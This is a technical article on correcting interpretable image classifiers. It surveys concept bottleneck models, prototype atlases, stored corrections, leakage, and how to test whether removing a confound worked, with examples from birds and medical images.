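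One neuro-symbolic classifier, which combines a neural network with explicit symbols, has two modules. The first turns a picture into a table with a row for each object, listing its shape, size, colour and material. The second predicts the class from this table. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, then estimates how much each entry contributed to the prediction. The user sets rules for which entries should or should not matter, in one image, one class or the whole data set. Training penalises the classifier when its attributions break these rules.

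They tested this on computer-generated scenes of simple 3D objects. Scenes in the first of three classes contain a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images the cube is always grey, but in the test images it can be any colour. A mask over pixels can't correct this confound, because the grey pixels are also the cube's pixels. The table gives accuracy in per cent on validation images, which have the confounds, and on test images, which don't.

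| Classifier and feedback | With confounds | Without confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, none | 99.6 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary network, masks around the relevant objects | 99.7 | 70.8 |
| Neuro-symbolic classifier, none | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Neuro-symbolic classifier, the true class rules | 100.0 | 91.3 |

The last row shows a large improvement, but the simulated user had told the classifier exactly which properties define each class. A reviewer who could do that might not need a learnt classifier. A fairer test of what a reviewer could contribute used only the rule "never use grey", and accuracy on the first class rose from 53% to 84%.

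Accuracy over all three classes rose much less, from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since this figure is an average over the classes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because results varied considerably between training runs. Even so, a rule that was correct for every class seems to have helped one class and hurt the others, so anyone who adds such a rule should check each class separately.

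Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting also relied on a module that had learnt from labels for every object's properties. They assumed that this module was nearly perfect and focused on correcting the second, a classifier that takes the properties as input. When given the true properties, the corrected classifier made almost no errors, so many of the remaining errors came from properties that the first module had got wrong, which rules about concepts can't correct.

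### Merging and deleting without retraining the encoder

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) presents a method that learns concepts without labels or pairs. An encoder learns to divide each scene into objects and each object's code into blocks, which ideally correspond to properties such as colour. A clustering algorithm then groups similar codes within each block. The method stores representative codes from each cluster in a list and labels a new object by finding the nearest stored code in each block.

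The list makes corrections simple. If two clusters stand for purple, the user gives them the same number. To delete a concept, the user deletes its stored codes, and to add one, the user stores the codes of a few examples under a new number. The encoder stays the same, but any classifier that uses the concepts may need refitting.

To test the corrections, the researchers made Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. For example, all the 1s might be yellow spheres. The solver sees up to ten example pictures of each digit and must then interpret 51 pictures in the grid. One mistake can make the puzzle unsolvable. If errors were independent, a solver that read 99% of the pictures correctly would solve only about 60% of the puzzles.

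The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved in the harder version, where shape, colour, size and material all matter.

| Feedback | 1 example per digit | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 12.4 | 26.6 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| Simulated person | 3.2 | 36.2 | 44.8 | 49.0 |

The simulated person was a decision tree trained to predict the objects' true properties from the concepts. The software deleted the concepts that the tree hardly used. The scores therefore show how much the right deletions can help, but not whether a person would identify them. With 16 blocks, most containing up to 50 concepts, a real reviewer might have to inspect hundreds of clusters. The simulation also did not include deciding which clusters to merge.

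GPT-4 described example images of each concept, and the software deleted the concept if the descriptions had nothing in common. This helped when the solver had few examples of each digit but did harm when it had more. The descriptions were inconsistent, so the software deleted too many concepts. A current model might describe the images better than GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but the result shows that deleting concepts carelessly can be worse than keeping them all.

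The averages also hide large differences between training runs. The paper also gives a second set of averages that excludes one network whose initial codes were poor. Comparing the two sets shows that, with five examples per digit, the three networks solved about 88%, 45% and 1% of the puzzles after the simulated feedback. Deleting and merging clusters can't help much when the encoder has failed to separate the properties.

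The researchers also added the concepts "left" and "right", which the clustering had not found because position varies continuously. They either merged the existing position clusters into two groups or replaced them with the codes of chosen examples. Both methods worked in the one network they tried. A doctor might similarly divide a continuous measurement, such as the width of a joint space, into "normal" and "narrowed". The list can store that division, but someone has to choose the cutoff.

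### Building a concept with an expert

In all these methods, the network proposes concepts first and a person corrects them. Experts often know which concepts they want but can't list everything that belongs to each one. A psychiatrist can easily name "anxiety" as a concept, but would take much longer to list every diagnosis code and drug that indicates it in a hospital's records.

*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a method for this kind of data. The expert starts each concept with one feature, such as the code for generalised anxiety. The software then proposes further features one at a time, and the expert accepts or rejects each. A patient has the concept if their record contains at least one accepted feature. A simple model, logistic regression, predicts the label from the concepts.

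The software estimates how much each unused feature would improve the predictions, keeps the best 5%, and proposes the one the expert is most likely to accept. It assumes that features are related if they tend to occur in the same records, so an expert who accepted one anxiety drug will probably accept another. Ranking by predictive value alone would work less well, because insomnia might predict the same outcomes as anxiety, and the software would then keep proposing insomnia codes for the anxiety concept.

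Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on two data sets. One contained restaurant reviews, labelled with the restaurant's rating. The other contained records of patients with depression, labelled by whether a doctor prescribed an atypical antipsychotic within a year of the first antidepressant. They wrote the correct concept definitions themselves, after talking to a psychiatrist about the medical ones. A simulated user accepted every proposal that matched these definitions. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten proposals per concept.

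| Method | Concepts, restaurants | Concepts, patients | Label, restaurants | Label, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject features | 70.7 | 77.8 | 78.0 | 60.6 |
| Label whole cases | 61.2 | 59.8 | 75.3 | 58.1 |
| Topic model with words chosen by the user | 59.6 | 64.8 | 81.1 | 61.1 |
| Random forest, no concepts | – | – | 93.5 | 67.0 |

Accepting or rejecting features gave the most accurate concepts in both data sets, but it predicted the labels less accurately than a random forest that used all the features directly. The difference was 15.5 percentage points for restaurants and 6.4 for patients. Both data sets had equal numbers of each label, so guessing would score 50%, and the model for patients was only modestly better at 60.6%.

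The method depends on the expert's judgement, because a single accepted feature is enough to assign a concept. Doctors prescribe lorazepam for both anxiety and seizures, so if the expert accepts it as a sign of anxiety, the method may label a patient with epilepsy as anxious. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave open how accurately real people would judge the proposals, and note that an expert could accept a feature that makes the concept worse.

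Some evidence suggests that people find it hard to choose useful concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the concepts people identified in examples varied widely. A model that used these concepts performed worse than one that used concepts it had found itself. In another study the paper describes, participants preferred to see no more than 32 concepts.

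*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes software that offers an expert a varied set of concepts that help predict the label. The expert picks one that makes sense, and the software then proposes others that work well alongside it. This repeats until the expert is satisfied with both the concepts and the accuracy. The expert can therefore reject meaningless concepts without having to guess which meaningful ones will be useful.

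### From simple shapes to medical images

Some of these methods depend on conditions that real images rarely meet. The concept swapping network assumes one object per image and one value per category. A skin lesion can be brown in the middle and black at the edge, so a codebook that selects a single colour would leave one out. The network also needs pairs of images labelled with the properties they share. A program can generate these pairs for coloured shapes, but a dermatologist would have to label pairs of lesions.

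The reconstruction loss is another difficulty because it adds up error over pixels. A shape's colour affects all of its pixels, but an irregular border may affect very few, even if the border matters more to the diagnosis. Stammer and colleagues warn that reconstruction may not be enough to learn fine-grained concepts. Their network would need a different training signal for most medical images.

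Keeping several editable examples of each concept is easier to transfer. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning*, Huy, Tran and colleagues (2025) built a classifier with an "atlas" that stores several prototypes for each named concept, such as an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Each prototype comes from part of a training image. The classifier compares a new X-ray with every prototype and predicts the disease from the similarities.

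Huy and colleagues could not build a usable atlas just by cutting out examples. They first tried using a vector from one image to find the same concept in others, but a vector for a pacemaker, for instance, failed to locate pacemakers in new images. They therefore trained an extra layer that pulls examples of the same concept together and pushes different concepts apart. The layer provides some of the separation that swapping achieves with simple shapes, but it uses images with concept labels instead of pairs.

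Doctors can go through the atlas and discard prototypes that show a shortcut instead of the concept. If the concept has other prototypes, it remains available, so this is safer than deleting its only representation. Adding a concept would be more work because someone would first have to label images for it. Huy and colleagues report F1 scores up to 4.5% higher than those of other interpretable methods on three medical data sets. These scores compare different classifier designs, so they do not show how much the doctors' corrections contribute.

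Software can now do some of the labelling. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) starts with features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a trained image network. The software names these features, merges names that mean almost the same thing, and uses a model to label which training images show each concept. It then trains a new concept layer on these labels.

In this design, renaming a concept before training can change what the new layer learns, because the model may select different images for "red patch on the wing" than for "red wing". A reviewer can therefore easily redefine a concept. However, a plausible but wrong name can create a new error, since the layer learns what the name describes even if the original feature responded to something else.

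Recent medical systems offer little of this flexibility once they are in use. In *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians correct a concept by choosing another of its predefined values, and the final classifier stays frozen. According to *Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026), regulations prevent products in clinical use from retraining on user feedback. A hospital that wanted to add a concept would then need a new version of the classifier, although a doctor can correct a concept's value for one patient immediately.

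## Correcting a concept in one case and reusing the correction

When a doctor corrects a concept's value for one patient, only that input to the final classifier changes, so the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a model computes the probability of severe arthritis from three concepts in a knee X-ray, using these invented numbers.

| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | After the correction |
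|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Narrowed joint space | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Smooth bone edges | −1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Constant | | | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 0.5 | −1.3 |

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts the total of 0.5 into a probability of 0.62. A clinician sees that the supposed bone spurs are an imaging artefact and sets their value to 0. The total drops to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21.

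Correcting a concept in one case doesn't change the model. If the next patient's X-ray has the same artefact, the model will probably make the same mistake, and someone will have to correct it again. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes this kind of correction from editing the image, for example by enhancing faint dots on a photograph of skin until the model detects them. Editing the image also affects only one case.

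### The first tests and their successors

Koh and colleagues tested interventions in 2020 by using software, rather than a radiologist, to replace the predicted concept values with the ones recorded in the data. On knee X-rays, where the model graded arthritis from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the root mean square error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Accuracy on birds also improved substantially, but only after the software corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. It picked the groups at random, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird being classified.

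Koh and colleagues thought the knee results hinted that a radiologist and a model might do better together than either alone, and wrote that proving this would take careful human studies. They called the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same concept values.

They also compared three ways of training. In an independent model, the final classifier learns from the true concept values. In a sequential model, it learns from the output of the already trained concept predictor. In a joint model, both parts train together, so the concept predictor can adjust its values to make classification easier. On birds, the joint model had the lowest error of the three without corrections, at 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, while an ordinary network had an error of 17.5%. The independent model gained more from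 corrections than the joint model, probably because its final classifier had learnt from true values, which corrections supply.

The way the software enters a correction also affects how well the correction works. The joint bird model passed raw scores to its final classifier, so the software had to enter an unusually low or high score from the training data instead of a 0 or a 1. Corrections worked better in a version that passed on probabilities, but its error without corrections was 22.4%.

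Recent tests of models with free-text concepts still simulate the user. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a classifier that reads a caption of the image. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the classifier most often got wrong. However, the software took that concept from the image's true class, so the result shows what someone who already knew the answer could achieve. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a better check, which shuffles which value each concept label changes to test whether it matters which concepts the software corrects. In one example, the model wrongly labels an image "barbershop" because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop", and deleting the concept fixes the label. Since the concept contains the name of the class, deleting it is close to correcting the label directly.

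### Which concept to ask about first

Nobody will check 112 bird attributes for every photograph, so the software has to select which ones to show. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared several rules for this in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. The simplest useful rule picks the most uncertain concept, the one with a value closest to 0.5. In the knee example, that is the narrowed joint space, at 0.2.

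Another rule picks the concept whose correction would be expected to change the prediction most:

score = (1 − c) × D(y₀, y) + c × D(y₁, y)

Here c is the concept's predicted value, y is the current prediction, and y₀ and y₁ are the predictions with the concept set to 0 and 1. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

| Concept | Predicted value | Probability if absent | Probability if present | Score |
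|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.039 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| Smooth bone edges | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.011 |

This rule picks the bone spurs and finds the error. The uncertainty rule misses it because the model was confidently wrong.

On images of real birds, the uncertainty rule halved the error after 12 corrections, whereas random choice needed 43. But a person who looks at a wing can name its colour in one answer instead of answering yes or no for each colour. When Shin and colleagues counted corrections by group of related concepts, the uncertainty rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and random choice needed 11. This more realistic count reduces the saving from 72% to 36%. On photographs of skin disease, the expected-change rule did best, but its advantage over random choice was smaller than on birds. Corrections were also more effective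 when the software could allocate more of them to difficult images instead of the same number to every image.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) chose which concept to ask about by combining the concept's uncertainty, its influence on the prediction and the cost of an answer. For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted experts and assigned a cost of 1 to concepts that anyone can recognise, such as a support device, and up to 10 to those that need a radiologist. Their rule beat any fixed order of questions, but the size of the gain is unclear because, for five questions, the abstract gives 5% to 10% and the results section gives 20% to 25%.

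One of their examples shows a weakness of simulated users. For a photograph of a bird in shadow with closed wings, the rule selects questions about the colour under the tail and the shape of the wing. A person could hardly make out either in the photograph, but the simulated user can answer because the data set gives every bird of a species the same values. In a hospital, answering such a question might require another scan, which would cost far more than looking at the existing image.

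The correct answer will therefore sometimes be "not visible", and the software has to handle it properly. Shin and colleagues tested the common practice of setting invisible concepts to zero. They used only bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A tern's black wings are still black when they are out of view, but a zero records them as not black. Leaving the model's own estimate in place would be safer.

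A newer method uses small decision trees to help choose questions. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) train the trees to imitate the final classifier, which also lets a person see which combinations of concepts affect the label. They report significant improvements on four data sets when the number of corrections is limited.

### Answers from people who are not sure

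Concept values are usually probabilities, so a reviewer could also enter a probability. If the clinician in the knee example thinks bone spurs are probably absent, she might enter 0.1, which gives a 25% probability of severe arthritis, or 0.4, which gives 38%. If the interface offers only the word "probably", its designer has to choose the number.

The standard bird data record whether each annotator was guessing, probably right or definitely right. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) found that translating "probably" into different numbers sometimes dramatically changed the accuracy after corrections. It also mattered which alternatives the doubt applied to. Someone who hesitates between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may be certain that it isn't round, and spreading the doubt over every shape discards that knowledge.

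They then collected more detailed answers from 89 people on Prolific. Each person looked at two bird photographs and, for all 28 groups of concepts, dragged bars to show how likely each option was. This produced 4,984 answers. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, but a few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants gave likely options too high a probability and unlikely ones too low, perhaps because rounding to 0 or 100 was less work.

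Some of these answers corrected a wrong prediction, and others made a right one wrong. Training the model on uncertain concept labels reduced the damage but did not eliminate it, and in simulations too much uncertainty during training was also harmful. The participants were lay people judging photographs of birds, and Collins and colleagues deliberately included many that models get wrong. Doctors may be better calibrated on X-rays, but the study did not test them.

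### When a correct answer makes the prediction worse

Even a reviewer who is certain and right can make a prediction worse by correcting a concept. One cause is labelling every bird of a species with the concept values of the majority. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, while a few have white. A model trained on majority values may recognise a white-bellied tern only if the concept is set to "black", so correcting it to "white" can turn a right label into a wrong one. The same problem could arise for a patient with an unusual form of a disease.

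The other main cause is leakage, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines as information in the model's concept values beyond the named concepts. Suppose a patient has severe arthritis with bone cysts but no bone spurs, and cysts are not one of the model's concepts. A joint model can lower its training loss by giving such patients a value of 0.45 for bone spurs instead of 0. The concept prediction still rounds to "absent", but the final classifier can use the 0.45 as a sign of disease.

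The weights from the knee example give a 57% probability of severe arthritis when the value is 0.6 for narrowed joint space and 0 for smooth bone edges. The radiologist correctly sets bone spurs to 0, but this also erases the hidden sign of cysts in the bone spur value, and the probability falls to 35%.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues had already found a case where correct interventions made a model worse. They trained a joint knee model with a weight of only 0.01 on the concept loss, so it could use the concept values for other purposes. Replacing those values with the true ones slightly increased the error. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this weight, which they set to 1 for knees and 0.01 for birds. Collins and colleagues cite that paper on heat maps that link concepts to the wrong parts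 of the image, and a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues on leakage.

Shin and colleagues' results on skin photographs are the strongest warning for medicine. In the sequential and joint models, correcting concepts raised the average error, whichever rule was used to select them. They suspect that this was partly due to leakage and partly to a list of concepts too short to determine the label, even when every concept is correct. Where corrections did help, the error was still about 29% after the software had corrected every concept.

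One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the final classifier uses it. In the example above, the 0.45 would become 0 and the hidden sign of cysts would disappear. Before any correction, the model would therefore underestimate this patient's arthritis. Shin and colleagues confirm that rounding raises the initial error, although a few well-chosen corrections remove much of the difference. Independent training also helps, because the final classifier is trained only on true concept values and so doesn't learn to use hidden signals.

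*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage with two scores for each concept. The first is how much more the concept's learnt value reveals about the label than its true value would, and the second makes the same comparison for the other concepts. The paper suggests using these scores to judge how risky it is to intervene on a concept, and an interface could display a warning next to the risky ones. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a similar measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, but have tested it mainly on synthetic data.

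### Training a model to use corrections

Most concept bottleneck models are trained without corrections, but *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) introduced IntCEM, a model trained with simulated ones.

IntCEM represents each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and computes both from the image. The final classifier receives a mixture of the two:

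mixture = p × present + (1 − p) × absent

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. If a user says that bone spurs are absent, p becomes 0 and only the "absent" vector remains.

In each IntCEM training step, the software corrects about a quarter of the concepts at random, then up to six more, one at a time. The loss includes the classification error before and after these extra corrections. The error after T extra corrections is weighted 1.1 to the power of T times as heavily as the error before them, so a mistake that remains after six counts about 1.8 times as much. IntCEM also learns which concept to have corrected next by imitating a rule that uses the correct label to pick the concept whose true value would most increase that label's probability.

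Without corrections, IntCEM was about as accurate as the older design, which lacks this training. It scored 78.0% on birds, compared with 79.0% for the older design, and did better on some other data sets. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts at random then raised accuracy by roughly 10% on birds and on photographs of celebrities. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen corrections outperformed the older design with corrections chosen by software that knew the right label.

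Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues warn that IntCEM is also more receptive to malicious corrections. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different family of models: those that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones. This matters for clinics because the corrections in IntCEM's training were simulated and always accurate, so the model was not trained to discount a doctor's mistakes.

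IntCEM's concept vectors also leaked more information than those of ordinary bottleneck models. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this may be healthy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) develops the argument. In an ordinary bottleneck, an intervention overwrites the number that carries the leaked information. In a model with two vectors per concept, it replaces one vector with another computed from the same image, so the leaked information can survive and keep the prediction accurate. According to the paper, several models designed to allow leakage respond to corrections at least as well as models with very little leakage, but this works only if the information about each concept stays in that concept's part of the representation, which training does not guarantee.

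This is a good argument against treating all leakage as harmful to interventions, but it doesn't help a reviewer looking for confounds. If both vectors for "bone spurs" also encode a hospital's stamp, a radiologist could correct every concept and the stamp would still affect the grade. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that such vectors tend to increase leakage and can make a model less interpretable than an ordinary bottleneck. For high-stakes use, I would accept somewhat lower accuracy to know that only the listed concepts affect the label.

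### Storing corrections for similar cases

Doctors will eventually stop correcting a mistake if they have to do it every week. To reduce this repetition, Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, added a memory to the model. When a user corrects an image, the software stores the correction with the image's vector from just before the concept predictor's last layer. If a new image's vector is close enough to a stored one, the software applies the same correction automatically.

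The memory is rarely used if the distance limit is too small, but with too large a limit, one patient's correction is applied to another patient with a different problem. Steinmann and colleagues looked for the largest distance at which reusing corrections did not lower overall accuracy.

They compared the memory with fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the corrected images and so changes its weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent. In both digit tasks, the model classified handwritten digits as even or odd.

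| Test images | No feedback | Memory | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, altered copies of corrected photographs | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits, one of them rare in training | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Digits with a colour confound in training | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

The memory helped in every case, but fine-tuning did much better on the colour confound, where the same kind of error affects many images. The bird test was also easier than it sounds, because Steinmann and colleagues simulated corrections on the test photographs and then tested the memory on copies of them with blur, noise or altered colours. Accuracy rose from 5% to 89% on the copies that the memory matched to a stored mistake. The overall gain of 4.3 points implies that the memory matched only about 5% of the copies, although the model misclassified about 35%. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether a correction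 would carry over to a different bird.

The memory can also flag likely mistakes for a person to check. On ordinary bird photographs, it was hardly better than the model's own confidence, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.84. When the training photographs contained a coloured patch that gave away the species, the model's confidence fell to 0.77. The memory still reached 0.85, but it needed a small number of photographs without the patch to do so.

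A user can inspect the memory of corrections and delete a bad entry, whereas removing one correction from a fine-tuned network is difficult. But until someone finds the bad entry, the software will repeat the error on every similar case. The software also judges similarity using the model's own vectors, so if those encode a hospital's stamp, two X-rays may count as similar because they come from the same hospital.

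A correction to one case, a stored correction and fine-tuning need different levels of control. A doctor can take responsibility for changing a concept value for one patient. A stored correction leaves the weights unchanged but affects later patients, including those of other doctors, so a second person should approve it. Fine-tuning can change predictions for any patient, so the whole model should be tested again.

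The memory should also not store everything that users enter. In the expert study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, only about half of the interventions corrected errors. Participants made the rest for other reasons, as lay users with an accurate model did in most of their interventions. The paper concludes that people used interventions to learn how the model behaves. This would also explain why the experts intervened less over time, although the paper can't fully rule out that they lost interest. A doctor might set "bone spurs" to 0 just to see what happens, so an interface that stores corrections should ask whether she is correcting the value or testing the model.

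## Testing whether a correction worked

Deleting a prototype or storing a correction affects later patients, so someone should test the changed classifier before it goes back into use. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of methods for removing confounds, researchers mostly confirm that a model avoids the confound they already knew about. This doesn't show that the model now relies on relevant features, because the model may have switched to a confound nobody has noticed.

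A more thorough acceptance test has six steps.

1. Before anyone edits the model, set aside the test images and write down what would count as a pass.
2. Include cases where the confound is absent, and cases where it points to the wrong label.
3. Report accuracy for every combination of label and confound, as well as the average.
4. Check whether other prototypes have taken over the rejected confound or picked up a new one.
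5. Make the same kind of change to randomly chosen prototypes and compare the results.
6. Repeat the test after every retraining.

### Choosing the test images

A team that uses its test set while correcting a model may tune the correction to the test. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews systems in which people correct the outlines that software draws around objects in images. One of them, XpertLoop, needed fewer rounds of correction than a simpler method, but its developers had used the test set to decide when to stop, so the number of rounds is not an independent measure of success.

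The test images also have to be new to the model. In another comparison that Sporring describes, five people outlined organoids (miniature organs grown in a laboratory) with two programs. One program's outlines scored higher on the images that people had corrected (0.76 compared with 0.72), but the other's scored higher on new images (0.51 compared with 0.42).

The second step is harder because the confound and the label nearly always occur together. If only 5% of a hospital's patients are healthy but have a suspicious mark on their X-rays, a random sample of 1,000 includes about 50 of them. An accuracy of 80% measured on 50 patients has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing this to 5 points requires about 250 such patients, which means a random sample of about 5,000. It is more efficient to search for these cases, perhaps at other hospitals, and to weight each group by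 its real frequency when calculating average accuracy.

Another option is to paste the mark into images or remove it, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches. Someone then has to check the altered images. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) used software to replace suspected confounds in training images and a second model to approve or reject the results. The replacements rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the approved images had the opposite type of background. In a test built from such images, a model could appear to ignore backgrounds because most of them had not changed.

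### The average and the worst group

The average alone is misleading, as an invented example shows. Half the patients in a test set have a disease, and a mark appears on the X-rays of 90% of these patients and 10% of the healthy ones. A reviewer rejects the prototype that responds to the mark, and the team retrains the classifier.

| Group | Share of test set (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
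|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, with mark | 45 | 95 | 86 |
| Disease, without mark | 5 | 55 | 82 |
| Healthy, with mark | 5 | 50 | 81 |
| Healthy, without mark | 45 | 96 | 88 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 91.2 | 86.5 |

Average accuracy falls by nearly five points, but accuracy in the worst group, healthy patients with the mark, rises from 50% to 81%. The decision to keep or undo the correction therefore depends on which measure is used.

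Which of them is right depends on where the hospital will use the classifier. If the mark keeps its present relationship to the disease, the correction does harm. Among 10,000 patients, the corrected classifier would miss 720 cases instead of 450 and raise 635 false alarms instead of 430.

The correction looks better if the mark is less reliable than in the test set, where it is misleading in 10% of cases. If the accuracy within each group and the frequency of the disease stay the same, the corrected classifier has the higher average accuracy once the mark is misleading in more than about 23% of cases. At a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the disease, average accuracy would be 74% without the correction and 84% with it.

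The correction may be worthwhile even where the mark remains a reliable sign of disease. Suppose a radiographer adds the mark whenever she suspects the disease. The uncorrected classifier's output then partly reflects her opinion, which the doctors already know. A second reader is most useful for patients whose disease she did not suspect, and among them the corrected classifier detects 82% of cases instead of 55%. This argument fails if the mark was added for a more ordinary reason, such as the ward a patient came from.

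Choosing better corrections may not recover all of the lost accuracy. Alavi added four confounds, including a corner patch and a coloured border, to photographs of cats and dogs, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It scored 99.2% on ordinary test images and 0% on the worst group. After training that removed the influence of all four confounds, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%. A network could reach only about 73% using the animals alone, so the original score had mostly measured how well the network recognised the added marks.

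### When one confound replaces another

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) showed that correcting one confound can make a network rely more on another. They made images of a car in the middle of a background, with an object beside it. The network had to decide whether the car was an urban type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images. The object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched in 95%. Both were misleading in only 0.25%.

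Li and colleagues then tried correction methods that use labels for one or both confounds. The table includes one of these, SUBG, which balances the training data across the labelled groups. The table's accuracies are percentages, calculated from the overall accuracies and gaps they report.

| Training | Ordinary mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
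| No correction | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Balanced by background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |

Balancing by object fixed the errors that objects caused, but accuracy on images with a misleading background fell from 82% to 33%, which is worse than guessing. The gap between this accuracy and that on the ordinary mix of images grew to 3.9 times its previous size. Yet accuracy on the worst group rose slightly, from 28.4% to 30.7%. A report limited to the average and the worst group would have missed most of the damage, which is why the third step is to report accuracy for every group.

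Balancing by both confounds prevented this, but accuracy on the ordinary mix dropped to 71%, probably because the rarest group left so few images to train on. The paper's own method, Last Layer Ensemble, did much better. It trains a separate final layer for each known kind of confound and uses another classifier to weight the layers for each image. Someone still has to name the kinds of confound in advance.

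These were ordinary networks and composite images, but prototype networks can behave similarly. For example, ProtoPDebug's network began to use the sea after reviewers had rejected other backgrounds.

Alavi explains the effect with a simplified linear model, in which each feature adds to or subtracts from the correct label's score. Suppose a real sign of disease is worth 2 points, a hospital stamp 1.5 and a dark border 2.5. The stamp and border are confounds, and each subtracts its points when it favours the wrong label. The classifier is right if the total score is above zero.

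| Test images | No correction | Stamp removed | Border removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confound misleads | 6 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Only the stamp misleads | 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the border misleads | 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Both mislead | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Removing the stamp causes new errors on images with a misleading border, because the stamp had helped outweigh the border. The lowest total still improves, from −2 to −0.5. Removing the border instead makes the classifier correct in every group, since the sign of disease outweighs the stamp. A reviewer who has found several confounds should therefore start with the strongest. If removing one confound causes new errors, the reviewer may need to remove another instead of restoring the first.

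Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark. Correcting only for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi discloses that AI tools drafted the paper's proofs and designed its experiments, so the theory is worth checking independently, although the simulations agree with it.

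### How to look for a replacement

A team can compare how much each remaining prototype contributes before and after the correction, because weight may shift to a prototype that responds to the same confound. It can also alter each suspected confound in the test images and see how the class scores change. Counting changed predictions is less reliable. When Alavi added eight confounds that all pointed to the same label, altering one rarely changed the prediction, because the other seven still pointed to that label. A test based on changed predictions found none of the eight in three of five training runs, whereas a test based on scores found them all.

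Heat maps may help show whether a correction worked, provided they come from a different method than the one used in the correction. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods of explanatory interactive learning, including Ross and colleagues' mask loss and Teso and Kersting's training on altered copies.

One of the six methods penalises a network when its GradCAM heat maps highlight the confound. On photographs of skin lesions, where the confound was coloured patches, this reduced the researchers' score for highlighting the patches from 35.2% to 0.9% when they measured it with GradCAM. When they used LIME, which approximates the model's behaviour around one image, the score fell only from 63.6% to 34.7%. The correction therefore looked much more effective when tested with the same heat-map method that was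 used in the penalty.

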